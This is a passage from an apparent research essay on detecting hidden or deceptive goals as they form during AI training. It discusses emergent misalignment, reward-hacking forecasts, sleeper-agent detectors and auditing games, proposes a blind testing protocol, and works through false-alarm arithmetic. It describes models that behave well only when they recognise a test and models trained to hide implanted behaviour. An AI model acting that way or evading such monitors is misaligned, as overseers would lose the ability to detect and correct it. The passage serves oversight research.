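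An adapter with few adjustable numbers can still produce a strong signal. Rao and colleagues recount that Turner and colleagues also observed a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. One way to look for such a transition is to check whether the adapter's weights suddenly change direction during training. If $v_t$ is the adapter's column or row at step $t$, the measure is the cosine of the angle between $v_{t-5}-v_t$ and $v_{t+5}-v_t$. It is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back on themselves. The formula doesn't refer to any particular trait, so a reliable link between this turn and misalignment would support target-agnostic detection.

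When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with risky financial advice, the model became misaligned again, but they saw no correlation between its misalignment scores and the adapter's sharp turn at around step 200. In later phases of training, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. These results come from one model and mainly one dataset. The paper also appears to compare the turn in a rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a run with larger adapters, so it may understate how closely the two match. Still, an overseer could not rely on the signal as it stands.

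Two papers give better evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model already has. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its initial training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added instead.

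Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With low-rank adapters, 3.4% of its answers became misaligned and its activations moved towards the existing misalignment direction. At rank 1, the cosine between the overall movement and this direction was 0.17, so only about 3% (0.17 squared) of the squared movement was along the misalignment direction. Without that component, the total distance would have been 1.5% shorter. A measure of total distance would therefore have responded almost entirely to other changes.

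But reuse isn't inevitable. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same data, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from the misalignment direction. The result also depends on the data, since training all the weights on bad medical advice did cause widespread misalignment. We therefore need experiments to find out how small a change a bad goal requires, and the answer may vary between training methods.

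Emergent misalignment is also an imperfect model of deception. In their 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues called it "obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive". They found that general misalignment reduced the training loss more efficiently than narrow misalignment, which helps explain why a small update produces general misalignment. A goal that includes hiding itself might need a larger update.

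### The case for extra machinery

A model that behaves well only while overseers are watching has more to do than one that simply behaves well. It needs a way to tell whether it is being trained or tested, an idea of what its overseers want, and a goal that extends beyond the current task. It also has to connect these so that the goal affects its behaviour only in some situations. If the parts form gradually, an internal measure could change before the model misbehaves.

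In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid with deadly lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route if the guardrail density is above 0.9 and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass the test, but only the second has to measure the density and compare it with a threshold. An observer could in principle find that computation during the test.

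The need for several parts could also create a delay like the one in grokking. Suppose deception improves the training result by $ab$, the product of two parts that each grow from 0 to 1. When both parts reach 0.1, a measure that tracks $a$ or $b$ would have moved a tenth of the way, but the benefit would be only a hundredth of its final size.

The same toy model shows why deception might not form. The slope of $ab$ is $b$ in the direction of $a$, and $a$ in the direction of $b$. If both parts start at zero, both slopes are zero, so training would not build either part for the sake of deception. They would first have to appear for other reasons, which seems possible because recognising a test question and knowing what people want are useful to an honest model too. An overseer might therefore see the parts form without reason to worry, and the final step that connected them might be small.

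Extra machinery could show up in the LLC even if the model's outputs were perfect, because the estimator also measures the loss at nearby weight settings. A deceptive model behaves well in training partly because it recognises training. If a small change in the weights disrupted that recognition, the model could misbehave and its loss would rise, whereas an honest model has no such weak point. The size of the effect depends on the safety margin. If the guardrail density in the test is close to 1, a small disturbance, such as moving the agent's threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, does not change the loss. A model that recognised training with a wide margin could likewise leave little trace in the LLC.

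The machinery may also be fairly easy to add to a model that already understands language. Santos-Grueiro needed only simple fine-tuning to make a 3-billion-parameter model respond to obvious signs of evaluation. But he trained it to do so deliberately, and a model that had to recognise realistic tests without such signs might need much more machinery. The extra-machinery argument is therefore most convincing for deception that has to survive careful testing, which is also the kind that worries overseers most.

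### No guarantee and no chance are different claims

The case against general measures combines claims of different kinds, and evidence could overturn only some of them.

| Claim | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs give equal values to any measure that uses only those outputs | Logical | Nothing further |
| A change of 5 on one input in a million moves the average by 0.000005 | Arithmetic | Nothing further |
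| LLC estimates are insensitive to very small data patterns | Mathematical | Conditions on gradients and curvature that may fail in large models |
| A deceptive model passes every test | Empirical | How well it recognises tests |
| Its behaviour differs only on very rare inputs | Empirical | What triggers the goal |
| The goal requires little internal change | Empirical | What the model can already do, and how it is trained |

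The logical claim implies that no measure based only on outputs from a limited set of inputs can guarantee detection if a deceptive model could match an honest one on those inputs. It doesn't imply the same for measures that use the weights. The weights determine what a model does on every input, so in principle they contain all the information about its behaviour, but that information is hard to extract. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. Perhaps no practical measure could guarantee detection from the weights either, which is plausible but would need a separate argument.

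(A guarantee is also worthless without a limit on false alarms. An alarm that sounds at every checkpoint will never miss a deceptive goal.)

None of the logical or mathematical steps proves the much stronger claim that no measure will work in practice. A single network that escapes a measure shows that the measure isn't guaranteed to work, but the measure might still catch most of the deceptive goals that training actually produces. Training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the data than others. In the bracket task, separately trained networks clustered around the two algorithms, which made them easier to study. Nobody knows whether deceptive models would also come in a few recognisable types, but if they did, knowledge of one could help overseers find others.

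## Testing a measure before the outcome is known

Researchers can learn how many deceptive goals a measure would catch in practice only by testing it on runs whose outcome they do not yet know, and they have hardly begun such tests. The evidence for early warning, including that from the LLC, is still almost entirely retrospective. Barez and colleagues argue that no early-warning signal counts as reliable until it has passed a prospective test.

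Setting some results aside is not quite enough to test a measure before the outcome is known. A researcher who fits a measure to small models and checks it on large ones avoids the worst of the hindsight bias. But if the large models already exist, she may still have chosen her formula, or which forecasts to publish, because of how well they did on those models.

### The nearest existing forecasts

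Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a sign of later grokking in the training loss over the first 400 steps. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one run that generalised, the network fitted its training pairs within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to do equally well on the held-out pairs. A reliable sign at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before that point.

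They propose oscillation as the sign. To measure it, they remove the slow trend from the loss curve and sum the squares of what remains, so doubling the size of the swings quadruples the score. The calculation doesn't require specifying a mechanism or using held-out data, which makes it one of the few target-agnostic measures proposed for forecasting. The outcome it is used to forecast is still specific, namely high accuracy on held-out pairs by step 10,000.

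The evidence consists of maps that show the early oscillation and the final accuracy for each combination of settings. The maps look similar, but Notsawo and colleagues drew them from finished runs, and they report no threshold and no forecasts for new runs. They also leave open whether more oscillation should mean more generalisation or less, which an observer would need to know to decide what level of oscillation predicts generalisation. Both maps may also just reflect the settings. Networks generalised most often with a small learning rate and small weight decay, and these are known before training starts. In a fair test, a forecast based on oscillation would therefore have to beat one based on the settings alone.

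Barez and colleagues say that researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues asked whether a developer could tell, before training a large model, that it would memorise a particular sequence. They made forecasts from smaller models and from early checkpoints of the large model's training run, and gave advice on dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They cared most about misses, because a miss leads the developer to train a full model that leaks the sequence, whereas a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run.

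Biderman and colleagues also found sequences that large models memorised even though nothing in the smaller models predicted it. They could find these only by looking at what the large models had memorised, so the study checked a method against known outcomes. But the method uses only information that a developer would have before the outcome is known.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast when larger models would start to beat chance on a task that smaller ones cannot do. They describe performance as

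$$A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on ordinary text, $B$ is performance at chance level, $A$ is the rate of improvement and $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task makes it improve sooner, at a higher value of $E$. With $D$ examples, the team found that

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

fits well. They estimate the constants from weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then reduce $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. For instance, with $k=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=1.7$, improvement begins at a loss of 2.39 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 2.16 after 100. With five examples in a prompt, it begins at 1.86.

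The team fitted this law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). On the exam-question and school mathematics benchmarks, the forecasts worked with about a quarter of the computing power that the first successful model needed. On the other two, they took about half.

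Some hindsight remains because the larger models already existed, and Snell and colleagues compared several versions of the formula by how close each came to the known results. On the mathematics test, one failed forecast lies between two successful ones. The team measured how far ahead it could forecast from the earlier success, although nobody waiting for the result could have known which of the three forecasts to believe.

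Snell and colleagues made one forecast before the result was known. Models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family solved at most 0.16% of the problems in a difficult programming benchmark. The team forecast that a version would begin to do better than chance at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest actual version has 70 billion. The distance from 70 to 325 billion parameters was only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats could be large in practice.

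To apply this method to a hidden goal, an overseer would need to fine-tune on a dataset of behavior that pursues the goal, and no such dataset exists for a goal that nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting reward hacking

The remaining forecasts concern reward hacking. According to Barez and colleagues, Abahana and colleagues (2026) sorted the changes between successive checkpoints into four types, including reward hacking and a general collapse in quality. Readers can't tell from their predictor's AUROC of 0.82 whether the team froze the predictor before or after seeing the outcomes. The score is also less impressive if the predictor is used as an alarm rather than to rank cases. If the scores of hacking and non-hacking cases followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flagged only 2% of non-hacking cases would catch only about 22% of the hacking.

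*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a signal that seems to change before behaviour does. The researchers probed a model at each checkpoint and combined the results into a score. At checkpoints where the model reward-hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. Where it already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score, the later rate was 25%. However, the researchers built the score to forecast a specific outcome, reward hacking, and they could make this comparison only after recording how often the model hacked 20 steps later.

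*SimHack* (2026) sets the strictest rule. Forecasters may study other runs, but they must predict when hacking will begin in a new run before that run starts. Hacking counts as having begun at the first step where at least half of the model's attempts involve it. The paper reports that the hacking rate before training does not determine this step. A model that rarely hacks at first may discover a trick and use it more and more, and several parts of the training recipe affect the timing.

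All these researchers could fit and score their forecasts because they had a test for the outcome. Even when the formula doesn't include the target, as in the grokking study, the scoring can still depend on it. Someone else has to know the answer if we want to find out how well a measure works when its designers have no test for the goal.

### Keeping the answer secret

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and another team tries to discover it. The second team can't tailor its methods to the answer because it doesn't know the answer, but the organisers can still check the result.

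*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for such games, each with an implanted behaviour, subtle in some and overt in others. The researchers trained the models not to confess, then compared how often an AI investigator succeeded with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model could help, but the investigator did best with tools that used only the model's answers, particularly those that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that had performed well by themselves did not help the investigator. Similarly, a progress measure may produce an excellent curve but not help the person interpreting it.

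These games start with a finished model, so they can't show whether anyone would have noticed the behaviour while it was forming. They also provide little information about false alarms, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour. An investigator that always reported one would never be wrong about whether it existed.

### A protocol for runs in progress

The same idea could work on checkpoints. The test needs a measuring team, a separate planting team and a referee, and it might go like this:

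1. The measuring team gives the referee its code, the data on which it will compute the measure, and the alarm threshold. It can't change them afterwards.
2. The planting team prepares 60 runs. In 20 it plants goals of several kinds, in 20 it teaches something harmless, such as a new writing style, and it leaves 20 alone. It discloses neither these numbers nor the kinds of goal.
3. The planting team knows what triggers each goal, so it can test every checkpoint privately. It records the onset, which is the first checkpoint at which the planted behaviour exceeds a rate fixed in advance.
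4. The referee releases the checkpoints one at a time, which forces the measuring team to compute everything live. The team must answer "alarm" or "no alarm" before it receives the next one.
5. After an alarm, the team has a fixed budget to work out what has changed, and it submits a written description.
6. The referee opens the planting team's records and scores both the alarms and the descriptions.

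The harmless runs matter as much as the planted ones. Planting a goal usually requires changing the training data, and a general measure may respond to that change even when the new data are harmless. A harmless run should therefore switch data at the same step as the planted run and change the model by about as much. The planting team could branch both runs from the same checkpoint, as Lin and Wang did in their experiments, and vary only the new data. The two runs would then have identical weights up to the switch.

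The planting team should also vary when it makes the switch. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, but the same data introduced later did not. A measure that catches goals planted late might miss those that form early, or vice versa.

Lead time is easy to score wrongly. If the onset comes after 100 checkpoints, an alarm that ignores the network and sounds at random at 2% of checkpoints will have sounded at least once beforehand in 87% of runs ($1-0.98^{100}$), often long before the onset. An early alarm in a planted run therefore counts in a measure's favour only if the alarm sounds less often in the matching harmless run over the same steps. Some methods also take time to produce a result. For example, the perturbation test of Lin and Wang requires training extra branches until they generalise, and the referee should subtract that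 delay from the lead.

To score identification, the referee could ask an independent judge to match the team's descriptions with the list of planted goals. Guessing would get about one of 20 right on average. The referee should also request descriptions for some untouched runs, because Barez and colleagues warn that tools for comparing two models sometimes report a feature as new when the model has only begun to represent an old feature differently.

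Even 60 runs would leave much doubt. If the measure caught all 20 planted goals, its true miss rate for goals of that kind could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Each run takes a lot of compute with a language model of realistic size, so the first tests would probably use small models or short periods of fine-tuning.

### What a 2% false-alarm rate means

Suppose that a measure did well in such a test. In practice it would face far fewer real cases. Take a run with 1,000 checkpoints, one of which is a real onset, and a measure that catches 98.2% of onsets and raises a false alarm at 2% of the other checkpoints, the rates that the seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues achieved for dangerous and safe checkpoints. The expected number of false alarms is $999 \times 0.02 \approx 20$. The share of alarms that are correct is about

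$$\frac{0.982}{0.982 + 999\times 0.02} \approx 0.047,$$

or roughly 5%.

In the original experiment, 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms (98%) were correct. The error rates are the same in the run with a single onset, but nearly half of the checkpoints in the original experiment were dangerous. For half of the alarms in the single-onset run to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000. If only one run in 100 developed a bad goal, an overseer using the original measure on all of them would see about 2,000 false alarms for each real one.

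An alarm that is right 5% of the time can still be worth having if a thorough check takes little effort and is reliable, because it reduces the checkpoints that need a close look from 1,000 to about 21. When the alarm is meant to detect a deceptive goal, the thorough check is the step most likely to fail. The overseer might also stop taking the alarms seriously after 15 or so investigations that found nothing.

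So far, the calculation has treated each checkpoint as a separate draw, but neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and tend to get similar scores. This dependence doesn't change the average of 20 false alarms. It does change how they are spread out, and therefore how many separate investigations they cause:

| Pattern of false alarms | Average number per run | Separate episodes per run | Chance of a run with none |
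|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | about 20 | almost zero |
| In blocks of ten checkpoints | 20 | 2 | 14% |
| All or nothing for a whole run | 20 | 0.02 | 98% |

If the false alarms come in blocks of ten, the overseer has about two false episodes and one real one to investigate, so about a third of the episodes are real. In the all-or-nothing case, the alarm is excellent in 98% of runs and useless in the other 2% because it sounds constantly.

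Waiting for two alarms in a row also helps less when errors are dependent. If errors were independent, waiting would reduce the expected false alarms from 20 to 0.4, and about 70% of the confirmed alarms would be correct, though the warning would come one checkpoint later. But if errors come in blocks of ten, a second false alarm nearly always follows the first, so waiting removes very few of them.

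Correlation between checkpoints in the same run also makes the error rates less certain. A standard correction divides the number of observations by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of checkpoints per run and $r$ is that correlation. The 468 checkpoints of Nghiem and colleagues came from 36 runs, so $m=13$. If $r$ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 67 independent checkpoints. The results of a test should therefore include the number of runs with a false alarm as well as the number of checkpoints with one.

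### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

The protocol measures how well people can find goals that other people have planted, and a goal that arises unprompted may differ in important ways. Even planted goals have no single detection rate. In *AuditBench*, how the researchers planted a behaviour greatly affected how often the investigator found it. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing harder still.

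A goal that researchers deliberately plant in a model may be unusually easy to detect. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt (in their example, the year 2024). Researchers built a detector from the model's activations on simple pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The pairs included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector recognised triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers attributed this result to the large difference between the model's activations with and without the trigger, which shows up along many directions. Training that rewards a sharp switch in behaviour presumably encourages such a difference, but a goal that develops slowly as a by-product of other training might never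 produce one.

Planted goals can be harder to detect than natural ones, because a team can train a model to hide a planted goal, while a goal that arises on its own might be clumsy and half-formed. A measure that misses blatant planted goals probably deserves little trust with subtle natural ones. Success on planted goals is harder to interpret, but it is more convincing if the measure works across many ways of planting them.

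A planting team could produce a more realistic bad goal by creating the conditions for one to develop instead of training it directly. Training on insecure code and on programming tasks that allow cheating has made models misbehave far beyond the training task. But the team would then have to test the model to find out whether it had acquired a bad goal and exactly what that goal was, so the team's estimate of when the goal appeared would only be as reliable as the test. If the model hid the goal from tests, the planting team would be in the same position as the overseer.

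Developers could also test a measure on unexpected behaviours that arise in ordinary training. They could fix the measure today, run it on every ordinary training run and lock away the results. When somebody later discovered an unexpected behaviour in one of the finished models, they could check whether the measure had raised an alarm, and how often it had done so in runs where nobody found anything. Emergent misalignment would have made a good test case if anyone had been keeping such records when researchers first noticed it. This method would be slow, perhaps yielding only a few cases a year, and it would count only the goals that somebody eventually discovers. If nobody discovered a model's hidden goal, its run would be recorded as uneventful, and a correct alarm on that run would be counted as false.
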